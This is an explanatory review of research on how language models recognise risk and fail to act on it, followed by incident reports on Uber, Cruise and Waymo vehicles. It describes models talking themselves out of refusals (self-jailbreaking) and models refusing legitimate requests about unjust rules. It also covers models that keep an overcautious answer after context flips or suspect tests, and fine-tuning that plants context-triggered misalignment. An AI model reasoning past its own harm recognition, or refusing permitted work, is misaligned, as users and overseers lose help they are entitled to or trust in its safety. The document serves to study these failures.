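Yong and Bach (2026) ran this test in *Self-Jailbreaking*, on models that had recognised the danger at first. They studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The models had received extra training on subjects such as mathematics and programming, with no harmful examples. They gave unsafe answers to less than 5% of 313 harmful prompts before this training and to between 60% and 95% afterwards.

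In roughly 20% to 60% of these failures, depending on the model, the chain of thought contained an excuse that had no basis in the prompt. When a user asked for help stealing card details from a shop's customers, for example, one model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. Other models treated a request as being for a story or for research. In more than 85% of the failures with an excuse, the model also wrote that the request was harmful or illegal. Three of the models correctly labelled 95% to 99% of the prompts as unsafe when asked.

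The excuses seem to have weakened the model's perception of harm. In 102 examples from one model, the researchers measured its internal signals before and after the sentence containing the excuse. The signal for perceived harm fell by 2.9 points, and a signal for willingness to comply rose by 3.1. When they had the model rewrite the sentence without an excuse, both signals barely changed. When they kept the excuse but strengthened the harm signal afterwards, the model refused more often. The model still had its refusal rule, but the harm signal had become too weak to trigger it. A model can therefore recognise a risk at the start of its reasoning and lose that recognition before it answers.

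The mathematics and programming training had also made the model more willing to comply before it wrote any excuse, much like raising a gate's threshold. Yong and Bach largely fixed the problem by adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to 1,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting model refused over 95% of harmful requests and performed as well as before on reasoning tests. But about 37% of its safe answers still came after a chain of thought that contained an excuse. The added examples had mainly made the model less compliant, so an excuse was no longer enough to make it help.

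These results don't explain all the failures. At least 40% of them contained no excuse, even in the models that made excuses most often. The models were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

### Recognised harms and missing rules

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, tried to measure understanding separately from refusal without looking inside the models. They gave 25 models pairs of prompts with the same risky aim, one abstract and one with more context. Each model first described the aim of each prompt and then, in a separate run, responded to it normally. In pairs where a model described the aim well enough both times, models refused the version with more context 17.5 percentage points less often and cooperated unsafely 10.7 points more often.

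Wang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise a risky aim and still respond differently to it. This is consistent with other considerations outweighing a risk the model recognised, but the model may also have missed the risk while responding. A model that describes an aim when asked may not represent it as strongly when it simply responds. Incomplete understanding may also have contributed, since the refusal rate fell by only 6.4 points among the pairs for which the model described every part of the aim correctly. The automated labels add some uncertainty, as they agreed with human reviewers 77% of the time about whether a model had refused, in a sample that included many borderline cases.

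*SayDo*, Alt's study of models controlling a robot, provides clearer evidence that the models recognised the risk, because most of their hazardous actions came after an explicit warning in their own output. The instruction to complete the task may have outweighed the hazard. To confirm this, researchers would have to remove the pressure to complete the task and check whether the models then stopped.

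Training may have barely taught OLMo-3-7B to refuse severe requests. A simple classifier could separate moral from neutral content in the model's activations with 100% accuracy, yet in one of Reblitz-Richardson's tests the model refused only about 17% of the most severe requests, while Llama-3.1-8B refused nine out of ten. Moral knowledge doesn't produce refusals without suitable training.

The surveillance results may similarly reflect a missing refusal rule. Mistral Nemo, the smallest model in Bugaud's study, assisted in all 60 of its responses about surveillance, which would be surprising if it had a rule for refusing such requests. Developers may have trained models mostly on clear crimes, or they may have decided to allow many kinds of monitoring because some are legal. But Bugaud didn't measure the harm signal, so the model may instead have missed the risk, or other factors may have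 outweighed it. Researchers could test this by strengthening that signal during surveillance requests. If the model still didn't refuse, a missing rule would be the more likely explanation.

### When the careful action becomes harmful

A refusal gate can also fail when a model recognises a danger but keeps following a rule that no longer prevents it. Suppose a model manages a file server, and an unknown process is writing a lot of data. The process matches a scheduled backup, so the careful choice is to record the activity and wait for a person. Then the monitoring system shows that the process is locking thousands of files, as ransomware does. Waiting is now harmful, so the model should stop the process.

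Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, call this a context flip. They gave 12 models 351 multiple-choice safety dilemmas, each with and without an update that changed the best answer. Their main measure covers only dilemmas that the model got right at first:

> Brittleness = P(model keeps its original answer after the update | original answer was correct)

For comparison, they did the same with everyday questions unrelated to safety. The first two columns of the table cover dilemmas over limited resources, such as money or power.

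| Model | Correct before update, resources | Brittleness, resources | Brittleness, all safety dilemmas | Brittleness, everyday questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 93.6% | 13.7% | 16.2% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.6% | 18.8% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.6% | 25.6% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 51.3% | 43.8% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 90.0% | 77.6% | 21.8% |
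| Average of all 12 | 93.8% | 37.5% | 32.4% | 15.1% |

A model's accuracy before the update barely predicted how well it would adapt. Llama-3.1-8B had one of the highest initial scores but kept its original answer in 90% of cases after the update. All 12 models were more brittle on safety dilemmas than on everyday questions, though for Qwen3-32B the difference was negligible. Average brittleness on everyday questions was nearly half that on safety dilemmas, so part of the problem may be a general difficulty with changed circumstances.

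Choi and Kwon also examined 121 written explanations of wrong answers from 11 models. Ten models mentioned the update in every explanation, and Llama-3.1-8B mentioned it in 59%. In 76% of all the explanations, the model rejected the type of action regardless of the circumstances. These failures therefore mostly fit cases of outweighed risk, in which a learned rule outweighs the new information. If the gate responds to the type of action, such as stopping a process or acting without permission, it can switch on careful behaviour that causes the harm it should prevent.

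Claude Sonnet 4.6 dismissed the update as fabricated or manipulative in 67% of its 21 explanations, compared with 3% for nine other models. Choi and Kwon consider this distrust excessive, partly because the model showed none on everyday questions, but they acknowledge that a model that accepts updates more readily may also be easier to manipulate. Some distrust is reasonable because attackers can insert false information into a model's input.

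External checkers can have the same weakness. In 24 further scenarios, including the file server, three automated checkers that received only the proposed action caught none of the harmful actions. A language model that also received the state of the system caught all 24 and raised no false alarms on the correct actions. The first three checkers could not tell harmful actions from correct ones, because "wait" is the same input whether the process is a backup or an attack. The language model's result is probably close to a best case, since it had exactly the information it needed.

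### Refusing to break bad rules

In *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), the gate's false alarms came from requests to break rules. The researchers created 1,290 cases in which a user asks for help getting round a rule. Some rules were sound and served as controls. The others were unjust, absurd, unfairly applied, imposed without proper authority, or subject to a justified exception. The researchers tested 18 model versions from seven families.

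The models declined 75.4% of requests to get round an indefensible rule, compared with 95.8% for a sound one. Some of these refusals were justified for another reason, because helping would have required dangerous knowledge, such as how to break into computer systems. The models still declined 59.6% of the requests that didn't require such knowledge. But the researchers counted any response that left the user unable to do what they had asked as a refusal, even if it offered sympathy and a legal alternative, so a user might find some of the refusals helpful.

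Grok 4 was more willing to help than the GPT-5.4 models, but it behaved as if it had a higher threshold for refusing rather than better judgement. It helped with 58.0% of the requests about indefensible rules, compared with 7.7% to 10.8% for the GPT-5.4 models. It also helped with 33.5% of the requests about sound rules.

According to an automated judge, the models considered whether the rule deserved to be followed in 57.5% of cases where it was indefensible, but they often refused anyway. Pattison and colleagues found that the judge overcounted such reasoning, so the real figure is probably lower. The pattern still suggests that a request to break a rule can itself trigger a refusal, even when the model has reasoned about whether the rule is defensible.

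Some evidence from models' activations suggests that false alarms differ from correct refusals. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the activations for wrongly refused requests overlapped with those for requests the model answered. If the model already represents the wrongly refused requests as harmless, a better harm detector may not prevent the false alarms, and developers may have to correct whatever else triggers the refusals.

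### Models that suspect a test

Almost all these figures come from tests, so they may overstate how often a model with an observation gate would refuse in ordinary use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* found no confirmed sabotage when four advanced models acted as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, and it also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that more capable models will probably also be better at hiding that they have recognised a test. Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In one context flip, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the scenario "carefully constructed" and kept to its original answer, which was now wrong. It might have accepted the same information from a real monitoring system.

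## Can fine-tuning make a language model's good behaviour depend on context?

Small experiments show that fine-tuning can make a language model's good behaviour depend on context. Some models gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary test questions but gave many more when the questions resembled harmful examples from their training. Other models learned a habit that was appropriate in one setting and carried it into another where it did harm. Neither line of research identified a risk detector, so the results are only indirect evidence about careful behaviour that depends on one. Adding good answers from the affected context to the training data removes much of the problem, but developers often don't know which context is affected.

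### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call behaviour misaligned when it conflicts with human values or interests. They call this effect emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many others.

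The usual test asks a model eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", and uses other language models to judge the answers. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recall in *Conditional misalignment* that 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompt looked like a programming task. Context therefore affected how often the model misbehaved from the start, although it also misbehaved without any cue.

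Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies for the misalignment that fine-tuning on bad examples can cause: mixing the bad examples with benign ones, training the model on benign examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour looks acceptable. All three greatly reduced misaligned answers to the standard questions, but some of these answers came back when a prompt resembled the bad training data or the instruction that had accompanied it. The researchers call this conditional misalignment.

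### Adding benign data

In the simplest experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish or seafood and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The researchers then asked each test question in an ordinary and a sea-themed version. Misaligned answers made up 8.7% of responses to a user bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% to a user who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% to a user choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner. There were none for the ordinary versions, such as being bored on a road trip. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness, so a developer who ran only the usual checks would have found nothing wrong.

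A second dataset combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. This time the cue was a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, which told the model to write its answer as a piece of text inside Python code. When the fine-tuning mix contained 20% insecure code, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned under this prompt. Without it, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1%, with up to 90% insecure code in the mix. Raising the share of insecure code from 20% to 90% increased GPT-4o's rate with the prompt only to 25.0%, but GPT-4.1's to 43.3%.

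Misalignment was much lower after further training on benign data. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when it was given the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without the prompt. This ratio is very rough, because 0.41% is only about ten of the 2,400 answers (100 answers to each of eight questions, across three training runs).

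The problem was larger in a more realistic case that Dubiński and colleagues cite. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that had learned to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored. Further safety training on conversations removed the resulting misalignment from conversational tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model carried out tasks as an agent.

### Making the bad behaviour look acceptable

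Developers can also keep the bad answers in the training data and change the requests. In one of Betley and colleagues' datasets, users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. Models trained on it showed no broad misalignment in the original tests. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3% of GPT-4o's.

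Inoculation prompting is a more general version of this idea. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for or explains the bad behaviour, then leaves it out when the model is in use. This should tie the behaviour to the instruction, so that the model behaves well without it. The researchers trained a model on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well on the standard questions, but it gave misaligned answers when given the harmless prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

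In another test, researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of tests that used the formatting of the 90 examples. Inoculated models, which were trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", almost never did so without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time when the researchers restored that instruction. Telling them never to adopt unexpected characters also made them claim to be Hitler at substantial rates. With one similar prompt, the rate was zero after some training runs and 90% after others, so a developer would struggle to guess in advance which prompts trigger the behaviour.

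Training on a model's own outputs (on-policy data) weakened the effect in some models. In these experiments, models learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions when instructed to. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own wrong answers, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned under that instruction, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's answers. Instructions similar or opposite to the training instruction no longer had any visible effect. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

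The other change was to include the reasoning that led to each wrong answer. This reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the training instruction from 18.4% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning works like a longer inoculation prompt, because it explains that the user wants a wrong answer. But generating the answers with reasoning and then deleting the reasoning text still reduced the rate to 6.3%. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from something other than the reasoning text, perhaps the format or a difference in the answers.

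### Why the cue survives

Dubiński and colleagues propose that a model can fit bad training data either by becoming worse in general or by becoming worse when features that accompany the bad examples are present. Benign data counteracts the general change, but it does little to weaken the link between bad behaviour and a feature that never appears in the benign examples.

In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) call that link a spurious correlation, meaning that a feature predicts the right output in training without being the reason for it. In the recipe data, every recipe with fish contained poison and no other recipe did. As with the delivery robot and its warning light, a model that relies on the cue does no worse in training. The sea-themed questions suggest that the model responds to the cue's meaning, since a question about the maritime industry shares hardly any words with a recipe.

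### When appropriate training data does harm

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* that removing bad examples before training isn't enough to avoid all this. They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples of behaviour that was appropriate in its context, such as choosing breeding animals by sex. They then tested the models on similar questions where the same behaviour would be wrong, such as choosing job applicants by sex. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

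| Appropriate training data | Tested on | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing animals by sex | Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Descriptions of risky acts, such as animals jumping off cliffs | Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

The researchers call this context confusion. Unlike emergent misalignment, it stayed mostly within the matching subject. After each of the three kinds of training, at most 2% of answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned, so a general safety test would have detected little of it. Shared wording explained part of the effect, but the models still gave misaligned answers at well above the original rate when the researchers reworded the questions as heavily as they could.

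They also looked for the effect in Dolly, a widely used public dataset for fine-tuning. They trained models on 391 examples that compare several options and choose one, such as a question about which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. They then asked questions of the same form about people, such as which groups of job applicants to avoid. These models gave more misaligned answers than models trained on 391 random examples from the same dataset.

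### What changes inside the model

Bakman and colleagues studied the confusion in the models' activations. For each subject, they found a direction for misaligned answers, much as other researchers had found one for harmfulness. Adding this direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers at a noticeable rate, while a random direction had less effect. The directions for the three subjects were almost unrelated, whereas earlier research on emergent misalignment had found that different bad datasets produce very similar directions.

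Next, they measured how fine-tuning had shifted the activations for the training questions. When they applied the same shift to the original model's activations for the test questions, that model also began to give misaligned answers. This suggests that the change in how the model represents a question can trigger the learned behaviour.

Fine-tuning would also move the model's representations of the test questions if they were similar to those of the training questions. If one step in a network turns an input *h* into *hW*, changing the weights by Δ*W* changes the output by *h*Δ*W*, so the outputs for similar inputs move in similar directions. In the original models, the representations of training and test questions were very similar, almost as similar as those of two training questions, and fine-tuning moved both in similar directions. Questions from unrelated datasets had representations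 less similar to those of the training questions, and these moved in less similar directions.

The researchers tested whether the similarity helped cause the misalignment by subtracting the average representation of the test questions from the activations during fine-tuning. This substantially reduced misalignment in most cases, but the models also learned the training data less completely. Their average error on it fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 in normal fine-tuning, so weaker learning may explain part of the improvement.

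The same explanation fits what happened when Bakman and colleagues added safety data to the 1,000 training examples on research data. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce misalignment on privacy questions, but adding just 50 good answers to privacy questions returned it to its original level. General examples probably start from different representations, so a model can learn from them without separating privacy questions from questions about research data. Learning from good answers to privacy questions requires separating the two.

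Putting good examples in the prompt, without further training, also nearly eliminated the problem, except for one model on gender equality. A general instruction to pay attention to context lowered misalignment on privacy by up to 6 percentage points but sometimes raised it on the other subjects.

### Whether the cue works like a gate

Dubiński and colleagues write that the remaining misalignment is behind a "contextual gate". As with the gates in earlier sections, a feature of the input selects between two kinds of behaviour, and tests without that feature can't reveal the difference. But the fine-tuned models behave well by default and badly when the cue is present, whereas a hazard gate turns careful behaviour on. In an unfamiliar situation that doesn't contain the cue or trigger the hazard gate, the fine-tuned model would usually behave well, but the gated agent wouldn't be careful.

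The cues also have little to do with risk. Requiring an answer to fit inside Python code, for example, puts nobody in more danger. Neither study measured an internal harm signal like the one that seems to drive refusals, so it is unknown whether that signal weakens when the cue appears. The experiments show that fine-tuning can attach good and bad behaviour to incidental features. Safety training could in principle attach caution to such features in the same way, if they accompanied every harmful request, but the studies did not test this.

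Context confusion is closer to a missed detection. A model that represents a question about applicants much like one about livestock resembles a gate whose encoder gives similar latents to safe and hazardous states. The comparison is only partial, because the same models answered nearly all the gender-equality questions acceptably before fine-tuning. They must have had enough information to tell the two settings apart, and fine-tuning made their answers depend less on that information.

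Both studies show that these effects can happen, but they don't establish how often. Dubiński and colleagues used large models but small datasets of deliberately bad behaviour, and call their method a toy setting. Bakman and colleagues used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and had another model write each training example together with a similar test question. They then made the test questions harder. Their Dolly result is more realistic, although they chose the 391 examples and wrote questions to match.

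### Training for the same behaviour in every context

Training a model to behave the same way with or without a cue is the right remedy only if the cue shouldn't change the answer. A model is already too consistent if it treats livestock and job applicants alike, or if it keeps waiting after it learns that a supposed backup is ransomware.

Mai and Kaczér add training examples that pair the cue with a good answer, without needing to know what it is. They take the opening sentences of random training prompts, in which users describe their situation, and attach them to unrelated harmless requests. A user might mention a flood of security alerts and then ask for the Instagram account of a film character. The request gets the same answer it would get without the opening.

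The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B with 5,400 examples of bad advice on security, law or medicine, plus 1,080 good answers to general questions. Between 7% and 15% of the bad-advice prompts (about 380 to 810) contained a usable opening. In the new method, 540 of the good answers are copies of the other 540 with one of these openings attached, so the openings no longer appear only with bad advice. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers when a sentence about the affected subject came before a standard question.

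| Data added to the bad advice | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| General good answers | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half of them plain copies | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half with openings from everyday chats | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half with openings from the bad-advice data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Openings from everyday chats produced most of the improvement. The model apparently learned from them not to let a sentence about the user's situation determine its answer to the next question. The method needs no extra computation and lowered performance on four harmless tasks by at most 1.3 percentage points. But the fine-tuned model still gave bad advice in response to 93–99% of direct questions about the affected subject, because the method doesn't correct the bad examples. The method also covers only cues that appear in the training prompts.

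When developers can find the bad examples, they can correct them instead. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) found that replacing harmful answers with good ones reduced emergent misalignment more than deleting them did. However, Mai and Kaczér say the paper did not test models with contextual cues.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) adapted inoculation prompting to data in which most examples combine a wanted and an unwanted trait. In one of their six tests, the wanted trait was answering in French and the unwanted one was writing in capitals. They took the 5% of examples that were clean, meaning free of the unwanted trait, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data, and paired them with varied ordinary prompts. The other examples kept the inoculation prompt. The unwanted trait appeared less often under ordinary prompts in all six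 tests, and the models kept more of the wanted trait on average. The method needs a reliable way to find clean examples, because mistaking mixed examples for clean ones made the unwanted trait much more common. The models also still show the unwanted trait when asked to.

Consistency training directly reduces the cue's effect on the model. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested it on three inoculated models that had learned dangerous advice about extreme sports. Restoring the training instruction made 28.9% to 40.4% of their answers misaligned. The researchers then trained each model to give the same answers with the instruction as it had given without it, using 200 of those earlier answers. Misaligned answers fell to almost zero, while the same amount of ordinary training helped only partly. Across this and two other kinds of bad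 advice, reworded and indirect versions of the instruction produced at most 4% misaligned answers, but the most extreme prompts, such as an order to be malicious and evil, still had a noticeable effect for two of the three kinds.

The same technique can spread the wrong behaviour. In another experiment, Gautam and colleagues trained a model to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers. The model then became more willing to play figures such as Hitler when facts about them followed a question, and its average alignment score fell from 77.8 to 48.0 out of 100. When the facts came before the question, the score rose from 52.6 to 62.5.

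In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models with deliberately induced faults. The training generally reduced emergent misalignment and the exploitation of scoring flaws, but increased sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Only 12% to 42% of the sycophancy runs reduced it, depending on the method. They suggest that consistency training tends to remove faults that vary with the prompt and to strengthen faults that are already stable.

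The work closest to refusal gates is Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*. They put each harmful request into several forms. Some, such as multiple-choice questions, have answers that a program can check. Others hide the request in wording meant to get past a model's refusals, and another language model has to judge the answers, less reliably. During training, they add a penalty for each hidden version:

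> Penalty = (error on the hidden version − error on the checkable versions)²

Suppose the model's error is 30% on the hidden versions and 10% on the checkable ones. A symmetric penalty could close the gap by making the model worse at the checkable versions. The researchers therefore treat the error on the checkable versions as a fixed target, so the penalty can only change how the model handles the hidden ones.

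Researchers measured how often a 14-billion-parameter model handled every version of a safety case correctly. On new cases built with different models and methods, it did so 13.7% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning, 60.8% with the fixed target at its best setting, and 8.8% with a symmetric penalty. The fixed-target method needs a checkable version of every case, and too large a penalty lowers accuracy, possibly because the model then ignores differences between prompts that should matter.

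## How have risk detectors performed in deployed systems?

Deployed risk detectors have a mixed record. The US Air Force credits one system, which pulls fighter aircraft up before they hit the ground, with saving at least a dozen pilots. That system uses a map and has no learned component. In three well-documented failures of automated cars, the sensors registered a person, an impact or a school bus, but a later judgement was wrong and the car drove on. A classifier that checks a coding agent's actions missed between 6% and 81% of the actions it should have stopped, depending on the test.

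### A gate that works from a map

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects pilots who are about to fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground, for instance because they are unconscious or disoriented. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) describes software that combines a digital terrain database with the aircraft's position and velocity to determine whether a collision with the ground is imminent. If it is, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up. The pilot takes the place of the task policy, and the pull-up is the recovery policy. According to Defence Blog, the system needs no action from the pilot, who can override it.

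The system intervenes late. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in one of its first saves, the system pulled an aircraft out of a steep attack dive a fraction of a second before impact. Triggering late lets pilots fly low on purpose, but it leaves little room for error in calculating the height needed to pull up. In two other cases, the pilots had lost consciousness under high acceleration, and the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet (790 and 1,220 metres) above the ground. According to Popular Science, both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to recover the aircraft.

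The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s. The totals probably differ because they date from different years. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to ground collisions and states that the system can prevent 98% of them. The number of saves alone can't confirm the 98% figure, because it excludes crashes that the system failed to prevent. It also doesn't show how often the system pulled up needlessly.

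This gate's task is easier than most because the ground doesn't move, engineers mapped it in advance, and the same manoeuvre works every time. The software doesn't have to recognise anything, but it also can't react to an obstacle that is missing from its database.

### A pedestrian with the wrong labels

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

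The car's software had to work out whether anything would cross the car's path. It classified each object and then predicted where the object would go, based on the object's earlier positions and the typical goal of its class. For example, it expected a vehicle to normally continue along its lane. The software assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary. It assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only if they were near a crosswalk. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions.

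| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object | Stationary or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
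| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking withheld |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm and plan to slow gradually |

The car's sensors detected the woman well in advance, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the evidence that she was moving across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that the software wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from crosswalks.

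The car could have stopped in time if the software had made a correct prediction as late as 2.6 seconds before impact. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and took 1.4 seconds to reach that rate, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 72 km/h. The car was roughly 50 metres from the woman when the software first classified her as a bicycle, but only about 22 metres away when the software recognised the emergency.

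The software then withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay was meant to give the system time to verify the hazard or the human operator time to take over. When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision, and Uber hadn't designed the system to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. Braking without the delay, within the same limits, would have reduced this only to about 56 km/h, so the earlier wrong predictions seem to have mattered more than the delay.

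The car's manufacturer, Volvo, had also fitted automatic emergency braking with its own detector, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

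The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, rather than the classification errors, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. For most of the last six seconds before the crash, the operator had been looking down towards where she kept her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid or soften the crash. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even if a collision is unavoidable. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking available.

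### A frontal impact mistaken for a side impact

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her too. Carrier Management (2024) describes an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which concluded that the taxi couldn't have predicted the accident. The taxi made its serious error after it hit her.

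After a collision, the taxi's software was designed to stay put or pull over, depending on the type of impact. Most of the woman's body was outside the view of the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The software classified the frontal impact as a side impact. The taxi therefore pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres), as Cruise acknowledged, and dragged the woman.

Pulling over is normally careful, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. This miss was unusual because the gate selected between two kinds of careful behaviour, and one of them, pulling over, was dangerous with a person under the car.

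The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, reported in *Automated Driving System* (2025) that Cruise recalled the software in all 950 affected vehicles in November 2023. Cruise stated that the updated version would have kept the taxi stationary in this incident. The company later ceased operations, so the update has no long record on the road.

### A car that stopped for the bus and then drove on

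Drivers in the US generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the children are clear. Waymo's driverless taxis often recognised such a bus and stopped, but then set off too early. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, one stopped beside a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to students getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

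Waymo explained the cause in its recall report to the regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included a feature that kept cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Afterwards, the software sometimes misclassified a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it on. The gate had switched on correctly, but a wrong prediction was enough to switch it off. Phan and colleagues' rover, by contrast, had a stricter test for returning control to its task policy than for taking it away.

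Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. By then, Waymo had identified 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

The school district in Austin, Texas, complained that five more violations had occurred after Waymo announced on 5 November that the update was in place, though some of the cars involved may not have received it yet. In early December the district provided seven buses for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars, and two or three more violations followed. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 by mid-January.

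In at least one later case, a person gave the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The NTSB describes this in its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop. Correcting the software's priorities couldn't have prevented the Waymo car's violation, because the car acted on a false report that the signals were off.

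The investigations are still open. In November 2026, NHTSA began a formal review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that Waymo reports no citations since March and that the review isn't a finding against the company. The NTSB hasn't yet determined a probable cause. Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

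### When the detector works, or nobody can tell

Other Waymo recalls show that careful behaviour can fail even when detection works. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, but only slowed down before driving in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) attributes the defect to the car's response, so a better flood detector wouldn't have helped.

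An earlier recall concerned collisions with chains and gates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object or how it responded, without separating the two.

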